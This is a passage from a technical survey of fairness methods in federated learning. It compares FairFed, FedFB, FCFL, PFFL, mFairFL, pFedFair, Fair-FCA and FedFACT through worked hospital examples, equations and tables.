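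Each denominator is a group's total across all hospitals, so a hospital needs these totals to compute its share of the gap. Even then, it can't tell from its own share which direction to adjust the model to reduce the overall gap.

Suppose the first hospital has 100 patients with complications in each group, and the model finds 90 in A and 60 in B. At the second hospital, it finds 150 of 300 in A and 90 of 100 in B. The first hospital has a 30-point gap in favour of A, but across both hospitals the model finds 60% of A's complications and 75% of B's. If the first hospital closed its gap by raising B's rate to 90%, the global gap would double from 15 points to 30.

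A penalty on the squared gap, $F^2$, has the same problem. Its gradient is $2F\,\nabla F$, so every hospital needs the current value of $F$, which also changes as the other hospitals train. A hospital with no B patients also has no local gap to correct.

The hospitals could try to avoid the problem by each training a locally fair model and then combining the models. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, prove that this can fail even when every client has the same mix of groups. In one two-client example, the combined model has a gap in selection rates of at least about 21 percentage points, however strict the local fairness limits are. Each model is fair on its own client's data, but the combined model also applies it to people from the other client.

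Averaging locally fair models every round, as FedAvg does, can produce a smaller gap. But Zeng and colleagues show that when the mix of groups differs between clients, for some data no choice of local limits removes the global gap, although training on pooled data would.

### Reweighing the records

The simplest correction happens before training. Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, adapted reweighing, which gives each record a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome:

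$$W(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the running example, A patients with complications make up 25% of all patients but would make up $0.5\times0.35=17.5\%$ if group and outcome were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 0.7, while each B patient with complications gets a weight of 1.75. After weighting, 35% of each group has complications.

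In local reweighing, each client computes the weights from its own records and sends nothing extra. In global reweighing, clients send the server their counts for each combination of group and outcome, with random noise added to protect individuals. The server adds up the counts, computes one set of weights and sends it back. Training then proceeds as usual.

Local weights can miss a global gap entirely. Suppose half of all patients at hospital 1 have complications and a fifth of those at hospital 2 do, regardless of group:

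| Patients with complications | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 470 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 50 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 230 of 1,000 |

Within each hospital, group and outcome are unrelated, so every local weight is 1 and reweighing changes nothing. Across all hospitals combined, 47% of A patients and 23% of B patients have complications. Global weights of 0.74 for A patients with complications and 1.52 for B patients with complications, with matching weights for the other patients, would bring both rates to 35%.

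But the global weights also create a gap inside hospital 1, where the weighted share of patients with complications becomes 38% in A and 64% in B. A model that can distinguish between the hospitals' patients may therefore learn to favour B patients at hospital 1.

Local and global weights are both meant to achieve demographic parity, because they remove the link between group and outcome from the training records. Neither method checks the model's decisions after training. Abay and colleagues point out that local weights are all 1 at a client with only one group. Global weights depend on which clients take part, so they become outdated if clients join or leave during training.

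Abay and colleagues also tried adding a fairness penalty to each client's loss. The penalty estimates how much information the decisions carry about the group, much like Hamman and Dutta's measure of disparity. Each client computes it from its own data, so it too can miss a global gap. Its strength is also hard to choose when clients have very different data.

### FairFed: changing the weight of each client

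*FairFed* lets clients use any local correction, such as reweighing, and adjusts each client's weight in the average. It aims for global fairness, measured by equal opportunity or demographic parity. For equal opportunity, a round goes as follows.

1. Each client tests the current model on its own data and computes its local gap $F_k$, its share of the global gap, and its accuracy. It needs the overall group totals for this, which the clients add up once before training.
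2. The server learns the global gap $F$ and the overall accuracy through secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals a sum but none of its terms. It sends both figures to the clients.
3. Each client computes its distance from the global gap, $D_k=|F-F_k|$. If it has nobody with the outcome in one of the groups, it uses the difference between its accuracy and the overall accuracy instead.
4. The clients find the average distance $\bar D$, again through secure aggregation, and each updates its weight:

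$$\omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k-\beta\,(D_k-\bar D).$$

5. The server averages the clients' new parameters with these weights, divided by their total.

The weights start at FedAvg's values, and $\beta$ controls how fast they change. In an example with three hospitals that hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the records, the global gap is 0.10, $\beta=1$ and the average distance is 0.06.

| | Local gap | Distance from global gap | Old weight | New weight |
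|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Hospital 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Hospital 1 loses influence because its gap differs from the global gap, not because it is unfair. With a global gap of 0.10, a hospital with no gap would lose as much weight as one with a gap of 0.20. The rule relies on the clients' local corrections to make the model fairer, and it mainly reduces the influence of clients whose corrections are a poor guide to the whole population.

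It can also have no effect when the global gap is large. In the earlier example of two locally fair hospitals with a global gap of 18 points, both hospitals' local gaps are equally far from the global gap, so their weights never change.

The formula has no lower limit on a weight either. If the gaps in the table stayed the same, hospital 1's weight would turn negative after nine rounds, and the server would then move the model away from that hospital's update. A small $\beta$ makes this less likely but also weakens the correction.

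### FedFB: changing the weight of each group

Zeng and colleagues designed FedFB to imitate a method for pooled data, FairBatch, which adjusts the weight of each combination of group and outcome during training. For demographic parity, it uses the fact that a group's selection rate equals its base rate plus its false positives and minus its false negatives:

$$q_g=p_g+\frac{FP_g}{n_g}-\frac{FN_g}{n_g}.$$

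In group B of the running example, this is $0.20+0.16-0.04=0.32$. The server can therefore calculate the gap in selection rates from each group's errors, which the clients can add up. FedFB uses the training loss instead of the error counts, so it only estimates the gap.

Let $L_{y,g}$ be the total loss on members of group $g$ with outcome $y$, divided by $n_g$. The clients together minimize

$$\sum_g\Bigl[\lambda_g L_{0,g}+\Bigl(\tfrac{2n_g}{n}-\lambda_g\Bigr)L_{1,g}\Bigr].$$

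When $\lambda_g=n_g/n$, this is the ordinary average loss. Raising $\lambda_g$ gives more weight to mistakes on people without the outcome and less to mistakes on people with it, so the model selects fewer people from group $g$.

Every few rounds, the clients send the server their contributions to the estimated gap along with their parameters. If the model selects too many A patients compared with B patients, the server updates

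$$\lambda_A\leftarrow\lambda_A+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt2},\qquad \lambda_B\leftarrow\lambda_B-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. In the running example, both weights start at 0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$, they become 0.57 and 0.43. In the next rounds, a mistake on an A patient without complications costs about a third more than a mistake on an A patient with them, and the reverse holds in group B. With more than two groups, the server compares each group with a reference group and makes larger changes where the gaps are larger.

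FedFB targets global fairness. It also covers equal opportunity and equalized odds, with different formulas for the gap. Because its weights depend only on the global gap, not the local ones, it can correct the 18-point gap that FairFed does not, provided the model can distinguish between some of the affected patients.

With two groups, however, the weights move by the same amount whether the gap is 20 points or 0.2, so they can overshoot their best values unless $\alpha$ shrinks. The proof that the weights reach those values covers only two groups and assumes very long training between updates.

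FedFB also reveals more information than FedAvg does. *FairFed* criticizes it for requiring clients to report the model's performance on each subgroup. Zeng and colleagues send these figures through secure aggregation, so the server needs to see only the totals, and offer a version that rounds each figure to 10 bits.

### FCFL: limits at every client

FairFed and FedFB could leave a large gap at one hospital if the overall gap is small. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, propose FCFL, which minimizes the worst client's loss while keeping every local disparity below a limit:

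$$\min_w\,\max_k\, l_k(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_k(w)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every client } k.$$

Each client can have its own limit on disparity. Cui and colleagues suggest setting these limits in proportion to the disparities of an unconstrained model. For example, if each limit is half the original disparity, a hospital with a 20-point gap has to reduce it to 10 points, and one with a 6-point gap has to reduce it to 3. Disparity can be measured using demographic parity or equal opportunity.

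Working only on the worst client can make another client the worst, so FCFL replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation that takes every client into account:

$$\delta\,\ln\sum_k e^{\,l_k/\delta}.$$

For two clients with losses of 0.6 and 0.5 and $\delta=0.1$, this gives 0.63. The approximation gets closer to the true maximum as $\delta$ shrinks during training. FCFL approximates the largest violation of the fairness limits in the same way.

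At each step, the server receives the clients' losses and disparities and the gradients of both. If the model meets the disparity limits, the server chooses an update direction that lowers the worst loss. Otherwise, it chooses one that reduces the violation without raising the worst loss. It finds the direction by solving a small optimization problem over combinations of the gradients, which is much easier than searching over all the model's parameters.

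The resulting model may still have a higher loss than necessary on clients other than the worst one. FCFL therefore lowers the average loss in a second stage, taking only steps that raise no client's loss and keep every disparity within its limit. This stage needs each client's gradients separately, so it cannot run under a protocol that reveals only their sum.

Some model always meets all the limits, because selecting everyone makes every disparity zero. But if the limits are strict and the clients differ a lot, the best shared model may not be much more useful than one that selects everyone. FCFL also can't set a limit at a hospital whose data include only one group.

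FCFL does not limit the global gap either. In the 18-point example, both hospitals already meet any local limit. Improving performance at the worst-served hospital would still tend to narrow the gap, but this is possible only if a better model for that hospital exists.

### Capping each group's loss

Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, avoid the problem of splitting a disparity by choosing a different criterion. They require the average loss in each group to stay below a cap $\zeta$:

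$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_k\ \sum_{i\text{ in group }g\text{ at client }k}\ell_i\ \le\ \zeta\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

Once the clients know the group's total size $n_g$, this is a sum of losses, so each can work on its own part.

A cap on each group's loss is also easier to optimize than a limit on the gap between groups' losses. For models such as logistic regression, each group's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so training can find the lowest point without getting stuck at a higher one. A sum of convex losses with positive weights is also convex, but the difference between two convex losses may have several low points.

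Their algorithm, PFFL, gives each group a multiplier $\lambda_g$, and the clients use FedAvg to minimize the overall loss plus $\sum_g\lambda_g(\text{loss}_g-\zeta)$. They also report how far each group's loss is from the cap. After a number of rounds, the server updates a running score for each group and turns the scores into multipliers:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g+\eta\,(\text{loss}_g-\zeta),\qquad \lambda_g=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_g}}{1+\sum_h e^{\theta_h}}.$$

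Suppose the cap is 0.5 and the losses are 0.4 in group A and 0.7 in group B. With $B=3$, both multipliers start at 1. With $\eta=5$, the scores become −0.5 and 1, and the multipliers become 0.42 for A and 1.89 for B. The clients then give group B's loss more weight in training. After the last round, the server returns the average of the models from all rounds.

If the cap is too low for any model to meet, PFFL may return no model. It rejects a model only when the loss exceeds the cap by more than about $M/B$, where $M$ is the largest possible average loss. With $M=1$ and $B=3$, it would accept a loss of 0.83 under a cap of 0.5. Raising $B$ makes the guarantee stricter but requires more rounds. The guarantee also weakens for groups with few records, and the convergence proof does not cover neural networks.

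A cap on each group's loss avoids one cause of levelling down, because it never requires one group's loss to rise just to match another's. It also permits inequality, since losses of 0.1 and 0.5 both satisfy a cap of 0.5.

Hu and colleagues add a stricter version with separate caps for people with and without the outcome, which comes closer to equalized odds. If the model misses at most 20% of complications in each group, both true positive rates lie between 80% and 100%, so they differ by at most 20 percentage points. In training, though, the caps apply to a smooth loss, so they limit the error rates only indirectly. No version enforces demographic parity, which even a model with zero loss can violate.

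An older method, FedMinMax, is a special case of PFFL with the cap set at zero. It minimizes only the worst group's loss rather than the average loss. Only a perfect model could meet a cap of zero, so the fairness guarantee means little.

### mFairFL: when clients pull in opposite directions

All of these corrections can help one hospital while making the model worse at another. *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces mFairFL, a method meant to prevent this while also enforcing group fairness. It requires a chosen statistic for each group to be within $\alpha$ of its value for the whole population. The statistic can come from demographic parity, equalized odds or equal error rates. As in PFFL, each group has a multiplier that grows while the model violates that group's limit.

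Clients send their losses, their fairness statistics for each group and the gradients of both. The server combines these into one gradient per client, $g_k$, and checks whether any two conflict. It measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, $\phi$, and compares it with a target $\hat\phi$ based on their similarity in earlier rounds. If $\phi$ is below the target, the server adjusts $g_k$ using the other client's gradient $g_j$:

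$$g_k\leftarrow g_k-\frac{\|g_k\|\bigl(\phi\sqrt{1-\hat\phi^2}-\hat\phi\sqrt{1-\phi^2}\bigr)}{\|g_j\|\sqrt{1-\hat\phi^2}}\;g_j.$$

When the target is zero, this removes the part of $g_k$ that points against $g_j$. Suppose a model has two parameters and two hospitals send the gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. A small step based on their average, $(1,\,0.5)$, would lower the first hospital's loss but raise the second's, because the average points partly against the second gradient. After the adjustment, the gradients are $(1.5,\,1.5)$ and $(0,1)$, and a small step based on their average, $(0.75,\,1.25)$, lowers the loss at both hospitals.

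With more than two clients, the order of the adjustments matters. The server uses the gradients of the highest-loss clients last, because Su and colleagues prove that the later a gradient is used, the lower the limit on how much it can conflict with the final average. The adjustment protects hospitals, but it helps groups only through the fairness multipliers.

The paper describes the whole population's value as the sum of the groups' averages. In the running example, the selection rates of 50% and 32% would add up to 82%, but the true overall rate is 41%. To compute the correct value, a server needs the size of each group at each client, which isn't in the list of what clients send. The paper also contradicts itself about whether raising one setting makes more or fewer clients keep their original gradients.

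### Clients that report false or unstable figures

FairFed, FedFB and mFairFL all trust clients to report their figures honestly and accurately. Xin, Lu and colleagues, in *OursFed*, published in March 2026, drop this assumption. Their method weights each client by its share of the data, $z_k$, and its local fairness:

$$\omega_k=\frac{z_k\,(1-b_k)}{\sum_j z_j\,(1-b_j)},$$

where $b_k$ is the client's local disparity for demographic parity. If the three hospitals in the FairFed example had selection-rate gaps of 0.22, 0.08 and 0.06, their weights would be 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. These are close to FairFed's, but OursFed always favours the fairer client, whatever the global gap.

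A client that gains influence or money by appearing fair has a reason to lie about its fairness. OursFed therefore offers a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of data $z$ and a reward $r$. A client with bias $b$, fairness $f=1-b$ and a cost of $c$ per unit of data gains $fr-cz$. Suppose two hospitals have fairness 0.9 and 0.6 and a cost of 1, and the server offers a large contract (9 units of data for a reward of 12) and a small one (3 units for 5). The fairer hospital gains 1.8 from the large contract and 1.5 from the small one. The less fair hospital would lose 1.8 on the large contract and break even on the small one, so neither gains by misrepresenting its fairness.

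The calculation multiplies the reward by the hospital's true fairness, which the server cannot observe directly. If the server based the reward on reported fairness instead, the less fair hospital could report 0.9, take the large contract and gain 1.8. The server therefore needs independent evidence, such as the quality of the model each hospital submits.

For honest clients with unstable data, OursFed smooths the disparity estimate by also using data from people with similar values of the sensitive attribute, such as nearby ages. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a few corrupted records.

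The analysis of OursFed treats the global disparity as a weighted average of the local disparities, which Wang and colleagues had shown to be wrong in general. Like FairFed, OursFed would leave the weights unchanged if every hospital were locally fair but the groups went to different hospitals. It also adds no fairness correction to the hospitals' own training, so if all the hospitals had the same local disparity, it would weight them only by how much data they have.

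Zhang and colleagues' FedFACT method controls global and local disparity during training by penalizing some kinds of mistakes more than others at each client.

### The training penalty and the measured disparity

These methods also differ in the information they use to correct the model.

| Method | Criterion | Level | What the correction uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity | Local or global | Recorded outcomes |
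| FairFed | Equal opportunity or demographic parity | Global | Decisions |
| FedFB | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Global | Training loss |
| FCFL | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Local | Gradient of the disparity |
| PFFL | Cap on each group's loss | Global | Training loss |
| mFairFL | Demographic parity, equalized odds or equal error rates | Global | Gradient of the disparity |
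| OursFed | Demographic parity | Local | Smoothed estimate from decisions |

An auditor measures disparity from decisions, but decisions have no useful gradient. If a patient's score rises from 0.30 to 0.31 and the threshold is 0.40, the decision stays the same, so the selection rate doesn't show whether the change helped. Methods that need a gradient replace the decisions with a smooth quantity, such as the average score in each group.

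The smooth version can be zero when the real gap is large. Suppose every A patient has a score of 0.42, while half of the B patients have 0.80 and half have 0.04. Both groups average 0.42, so a penalty on the difference in average scores is zero. But with a threshold of 0.4, the model selects all A patients and only half of the B patients. A steeper curve around the threshold would approximate the decisions more closely, but it would give almost no gradient for patients far from the threshold.

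FedFB's estimate has a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues prove that the formula gives the exact gap only when the loss counts each mistake as 1 and each correct prediction as 0. The usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, so it also penalizes correct predictions made without much confidence. With the running example's scores, this loss gives an estimated gap of 37 points between A and B, but the true gap is 18. If the server adjusted the weights until the estimate reached zero, the model could select too many B patients.

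This problem is partly avoidable, because the server needs only the size and direction of the gap to update the group weights. Clients could report actual errors for that step and keep the smooth loss for their own training. With any of these methods, clients could also set aside some records, add up the model's decisions on them as FairFed does, and use the measured gap to choose which round's model to keep.

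## Giving each client its own model or decision rule

All the training methods above produce one model that every hospital applies in the same way. If the hospitals serve different populations, they may keep more accuracy by using different models or decision rules. They can still learn from each other's data if they adapt a shared model, choose among several shared models, or apply different decision rules to the same scores.

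### When one fair model loses accuracy

*pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that must each satisfy demographic parity on their own data. The relationship between features, group and outcome is the same for every client, but the majority group differs.

In the earlier case, hospital 1 treats 900 A patients and 100 B patients, and hospital 2 treats 100 A patients and 900 B patients. The base rates at both are 50% for A and 20% for B. Even with a perfect predictor, each hospital must make some mistakes to equalize selection rates. Hospital 1 makes the fewest by selecting 50% of each group, which gives 30 B patients a place they don't need. Hospital 2 makes the fewest by selecting 20% of each group, which turns away 30 A patients who need one. Each hospital makes the wrong decision for 3% of its patients.

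In general, if the local majority makes up a share $m$ of a client's people, selecting everyone at the majority's base rate gives an error of $(1-m)\,|p_A-p_B|$. Using the other group's base rate gives $m\,|p_A-p_B|$. The difference is

$$(2m-1)\,|p_A-p_B|.$$

Here that is $0.8\times0.3$, or 24 percentage points. If most hospitals in the federation resembled hospital 1, the best single selection rate would be 50%, and hospital 2 would be wrong about 27% of its patients instead of 3%. (This is the bound that the proof in *pFedFair* supports. The printed statement has slips that make it trivial.)

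The argument assumes that a shared model selects the same percentage of people at every client. This holds if patients of the same group have the same mix of features at every hospital. If their features differ, one model can select 50% at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2.

Part of the gain also comes from giving up global fairness. When one hospital selects 50% of its patients and the other selects 20%, together they select 47% of A patients and 23% of B patients. Using a single selection rate for everyone would leave no gap between the groups, either within each hospital or across both. The case for separate models is therefore much stronger when a federation needs only local fairness.

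### pFedFair: a shared model with local corrections

pFedFair trains a shared model for accuracy and gives each client $k$ a personal version $w_k$ that also has to be fair. With $N$ clients, it minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_k\Bigl[L_k(w)+\lambda\min_{w_k}\Bigl\{L_k(w_k)+\eta\,\rho_k(w_k)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w_k-w\|^2\Bigr\}\Bigr].$$

$L_k$ is the ordinary loss, and $\rho_k$ measures how strongly the client's predictions depend on group membership. The last term keeps the personal parameters close to the shared ones. A round goes as follows.

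1. Each client computes how to change the shared parameters $w$ to lower its ordinary loss.
2. It fits its personal model $w_k$ by minimizing the expression in curly brackets.
3. It updates its copy of $w$ using both the ordinary loss and, with weight $\lambda$, the personal model's loss.
4. The server averages the copies. The personal models stay with the clients.

The published pseudocode leaves the fairness penalty out of step 2, although the objective includes it. Without the penalty, nothing in that step would make the personal model fairer.

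The setting $\gamma$ determines how much a client's model can differ from the others. Suppose a parameter's shared value is 1, the hospital's own fair optimum is 2, and its penalized loss is $(w_k-2)^2/2$. With $\gamma=1$, the personal value is 1.5. With $\gamma=9$, it is 1.1, and the hospital may keep most of its disparity.

Lei and colleagues justify this division of labour with a second result. If features relate to the outcome in the same way at every client, a client can obtain its best fair rule by starting from the most accurate rule and changing as few decisions as its fairness limit requires. Hospitals can therefore use each other's records to improve the prediction, and only the fairness correction has to be local. The justification fails if hospitals record complications differently, because the most accurate rule then also differs between them.

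### Fair-FCA: choosing among several shared models

A hospital with few patients may not have enough data to fit a personal model. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, instead sort clients into clusters that each train one model. In their method, Fair-FCA, the server sends every client all the cluster models, and client $i$ joins the cluster whose model $\Theta_c$ has the lowest value of

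$$\gamma\cdot\text{loss}_i(\Theta_c)+(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{gap}_i(\Theta_c).$$

The client measures both quantities on its own data. The fairness gap can be based on demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. The client then trains the chosen model without a fairness penalty, and the server averages the results within each cluster. Clients choose a model again in the next round.

Suppose a hospital has two models to choose from, one with a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20, and another with a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.05. The hospital chooses the more accurate model if $\gamma$ is above 0.6 and the fairer one if it is below. The loss and the gap are on different scales, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 doesn't mean that the two count equally.

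The clusters can change with $\gamma$. In one synthetic example, six of eight clients had similar data, and clustering by accuracy alone grouped those six together. Clustering by the gap alone instead grouped six clients in which the two demographic groups had identical data, even though two of these clients had quite different data from the other four.

With Fair-FCA, a hospital can only choose among the models that training produces. If all of them have a large gap at that hospital, it has no fair option. A hospital with few B patients may also pick a model whose gap looks small by chance.

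A variant, Fair-FL+HC, first trains one model with FedAvg and lets each client adapt it. It then groups clients by the distance between their models' parameters and by how unfair each client's model is on the other's data. Clients must test each other's models, which takes a lot of resources when there are many clients.

### Why personalization alone can improve fairness

With $\gamma=1$, Fair-FCA becomes an existing method that clusters clients only by loss. Yang and colleagues found that such methods can still reduce local disparity, as can methods that adapt a shared model to each client.

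Training together lets clients learn from more data on a scarce group. In census data on employment, people of colour with jobs made up only about 10% of the records in most states, so a state training alone had little data on them. Training with other states improved both accuracy and fairness. This benefit comes mainly from collaboration, and clustering can reduce it because each model then learns from fewer states.

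The other reason is that accuracy and fairness sometimes require the same change. If men and women at a client have similar data, a model that fits the client better will usually fit both groups better. This did not hold for income, where the groups' data differed more. As in Chang and Shokri's experiments, collaboration made the models more accurate but less fair than the models states trained alone, and personalization recovered only a little of the lost fairness.

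Yang and colleagues also prove, under fairly restrictive conditions, that clustering can narrow the gap in true positive rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best threshold is 0.4 in one cluster of hospitals and 0.6 in another, and a shared model uses 0.5. In the first cluster, raising the threshold to 0.5 widens the gap from 5 points to 15, because many B patients with complications have scores just above 0.4. In the second, lowering it to 0.5 narrows the gap from 10 points to 5. If the first cluster has three quarters of each group's complications, the overall gap is 6.25 points with separate thresholds and 12.5 with the shared one. If it has only a quarter, the shared threshold is fairer, with a gap of 7.5 points instead of 8.75.

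### Solving for target error rates

Neither pFedFair nor Fair-FCA lets a regulator set a global limit. In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan, Xu and colleagues meet both global and local limits by adjusting the trained model's decisions without changing the model itself. For a yes-or-no outcome, their method has four steps.

1. The clients train a model with FedAvg. Its inputs can include a person's group and client.
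2. Each client counts how often the model is right for each combination of group and outcome, and sends the server these figures as shares of its data.
3. The server solves a linear program. The unknowns are a target true positive rate and a target true negative rate ($1-\text{FPR}$) for each group at each client. The program maximizes accuracy while keeping the global and local gaps within their limits.
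4. Each client reaches its targets by mixing three rules at random: follow the model, always answer yes, and always answer no.

Let $s$ and $t$ be the target true positive and true negative rates for one group at one client, and let TPR and TNR be the model's actual rates. The client follows the model with probability $\beta_0$, answers yes with probability $\beta_1$ and answers no with probability $\beta_2$, where

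$$\beta_0=\frac{s+t-1}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1},\qquad \beta_1=s-\beta_0\,\text{TPR},\qquad \beta_2=t-\beta_0\,\text{TNR}.$$

In the earlier example, the model is fair at each of two hospitals but has a global gap of 18 points. Its TPR is 0.9 at hospital 1 and 0.6 at hospital 2, for both groups. Suppose its FPR is 0.1 at hospital 1 and 0.2 at hospital 2, and the patients are as follows.

| Patients with and without complications | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
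|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 and 400 | 100 and 100 |
| Group B | 100 and 100 | 400 and 400 |

Solving the program for exact equal opportunity gives these results.

| | Original | Global limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at hospital 1, A and B | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.825 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| TPR at hospital 2, A and B | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Global TPR, A and B | 0.84 and 0.66 | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
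| Overall accuracy | 80% | 76.7% | 73.3% |

With only a global limit, hospital 2 rejects every A patient. The A patients whom the model would otherwise select there have a risk of 0.75, compared with 0.9 at hospital 1, so rejecting them reduces accuracy less. The global gap disappears, but hospital 2 now has a gap of 60 points.

With both limits, the two hospitals must have the same TPR, and the program lowers hospital 1's to match hospital 2's. Hospital 1 has $\beta_0=2/3$ and $\beta_2=1/3$, so it follows the model for two thirds of its patients and turns away the rest whatever their symptoms. This levelling down misses 150 more complications and helps nobody at hospital 2.

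The solution depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. If a missed complication is 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary place, it is better to raise hospital 2's TPR to 0.9 by admitting three quarters of its patients without consulting the model. This change would find 150 more complications and create 300 more unnecessary places. The objective is linear, so the hospitals could easily add such weights to it.

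### What the random mixing gives up

The three rules that a client mixes correspond to the corners of a triangle, and the program considers only the combinations of TPR and TNR inside it. A detailed score allows more combinations, because the client can also move the threshold. The triangle is therefore an inner approximation, meaning that the client can achieve every combination inside it but may be able to do better with one outside it.

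The program can thus overstate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness, because raising a threshold usually loses less accuracy than rejecting people at random. If hospital 1 lowered its TPR to 0.6 by raising its threshold, its FPR might fall to 0.01, whereas random rejection gives 0.067. Its accuracy would then be 79.5% instead of 76.7%.

Duan and colleagues chose the triangle because the computation needed to find the full region grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. This is a good reason for a task with many diagnoses, but a weak one for a yes-or-no decision, where each hospital could send its counts at several thresholds instead of one. If the score takes only two values in each group, as in the running example, the triangle covers the full region.

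### FedFACT: thresholds from global and local multipliers

In FedFACT, Zhang and colleagues start from the form of the most accurate rule that satisfies limits on both the global and local fairness gaps. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule corrects for the global gap, and each client $k$ has its own multiplier $\mu_k$ for its local gap. A multiplier is zero if the rule would satisfy the corresponding limit without it.

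For two groups, demographic parity and a yes-or-no decision, the best rule that knows a patient's group has a separate risk threshold for each group at each hospital. If A has the higher selection rate, the thresholds are

$$\frac12+\frac12\left(\frac{\lambda}{\pi_A}+\frac{\mu_k}{\pi_{A,k}}\right)\ \text{for A},\qquad \frac12-\frac12\left(\frac{\lambda}{\pi_B}+\frac{\mu_k}{\pi_{B,k}}\right)\ \text{for B}.$$

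Here $\pi_A$ is the share of all patients who belong to group A, and $\pi_{A,k}$ is the share who belong to A and attend hospital $k$. (The formula measures gaps between the two groups. FedFACT compares each group with the whole population, which only rescales the multipliers.)

Return to the hospitals with 900 A and 100 B patients, and 100 and 900. If $\lambda=0.02$, $\mu_1=0.01$ and $\mu_2=0$, the thresholds are:

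| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.531 | 0.380 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.520 | 0.480 |

The global multiplier moves a group's threshold by the same amount at every hospital, while the local one affects only hospital 1. The local multiplier moves B's threshold much further than A's because B is the smaller group at that hospital.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the rule adjusts the probability of each in a similar way and chooses the outcome with the highest adjusted probability. One version of FedFACT applies the correction during training, and another applies it afterwards.

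#### The in-processing version

The in-processing version does not use group membership at decision time, so the best threshold depends on how likely the patient is to belong to each group, as with pooled data. If patients with the same features have the same risk in both groups, the threshold for a patient at hospital 1 who is 80% likely to belong to A is $0.8\times0.531+0.2\times0.380$, or about 0.50.

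Because the hospitals know which group each training record belongs to, they can build the correction into the loss without calculating these probabilities. Each record counts partly towards "yes" and partly towards "no". With the multipliers above and a constant of 0.1 that keeps the weights positive, a patient without complications at hospital 1 counts 1.1 towards "no". Such a patient also counts 0.34 towards "yes" if in group B, but only 0.04 if in group A.

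1. Each client averages the predictions of a shared model and a local one. It gives more weight to whichever has had the lower loss.
2. It measures its disparity and updates $\mu_k$. It also calculates its contribution to the global disparity.
3. It trains both models with the corrected loss.
4. It sends the server the change in the shared model and its contribution to the update of $\lambda$. The local model and $\mu_k$ stay with the client.
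5. The server averages the changes, updates $\lambda$ and returns both to the clients.

The convergence guarantee applies to a combination of the models from all rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that combining only the models from the last few rounds, or even using the last model alone, gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness in practice.

#### The post-processing version

The post-processing version uses group membership for every decision. It starts from a trained model and searches only for the multipliers. The server sends out $\lambda$, each client finds the best $\mu_k$ for its own data, and the clients report how $\lambda$ should change. For demographic parity, this search needs people's scores and groups but not their outcomes, so it relies on the scores being accurate. If the model underestimates B patients' risk, the rule may equalize selection rates but choose thresholds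 that don't maximize accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues replace a maximum with a smooth approximation to make the search easier, and state that the resulting problem is convex. The approximation they print, an average weighted towards the larger values, is not convex in general. The logarithmic approximation in FCFL would be a safer choice because it is convex.

### Random decisions about individuals

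The methods differ in what a hospital must know and do when it decides about a patient.

| Method | Limits it targets | Uses group at decision time | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| pFedFair | Local | Not required | No |
| Fair-FCA | Local | Not required | No |
| Duan and colleagues | Global and local | Yes | Yes |
| FedFACT, in-processing | Global and local | No | Only in the theoretical version |
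| FedFACT, post-processing | Global and local | Yes | Only to break ties |

Random mixing can treat two identical patients at the same hospital differently, and a doctor can't give the patient who is turned away a medical reason. A lottery is easier to defend when people have equal claims to a scarce place. At hospital 1, however, random mixing turns away some patients at very high risk and may leave places empty.

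Fairness limits rarely require this much randomness. FedFACT's post-processing rule gives the same answer to everyone with the same score, group and hospital, but it assumes that scores are spread out continuously. If many patients share a score exactly on the threshold, the hospital may have to select some and not others. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores, which brings back a small lottery among nearly identical patients.

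### Different rules at different sites

In the FedFACT example, a B patient with a risk of 0.45 gets a place at hospital 1 but not at hospital 2. Patients who learned of this could reasonably object, especially if they could not choose their hospital. One could reply that hospitals already differ in capacity and admission policies, and that each is accountable for how it treats its own patients.

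The difference comes from the local limits. If the hospitals drop them, every $\mu_k$ is zero and each group has the same threshold everywhere. But a common threshold can leave large local gaps, as it would for the A patients at hospital 2 in the linear program. The federation has to decide whether using the same rules across hospitals matters more than having equal rates within each hospital.

### Needing to know the group

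A hospital can't apply group thresholds to patients whose group it doesn't know. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026), whose method also depends on group data, suggests predicting the group from other features when group labels are available only in training. This misclassifies atypical patients, so a patient in group B whose features resemble those of group A patients would get A's threshold.

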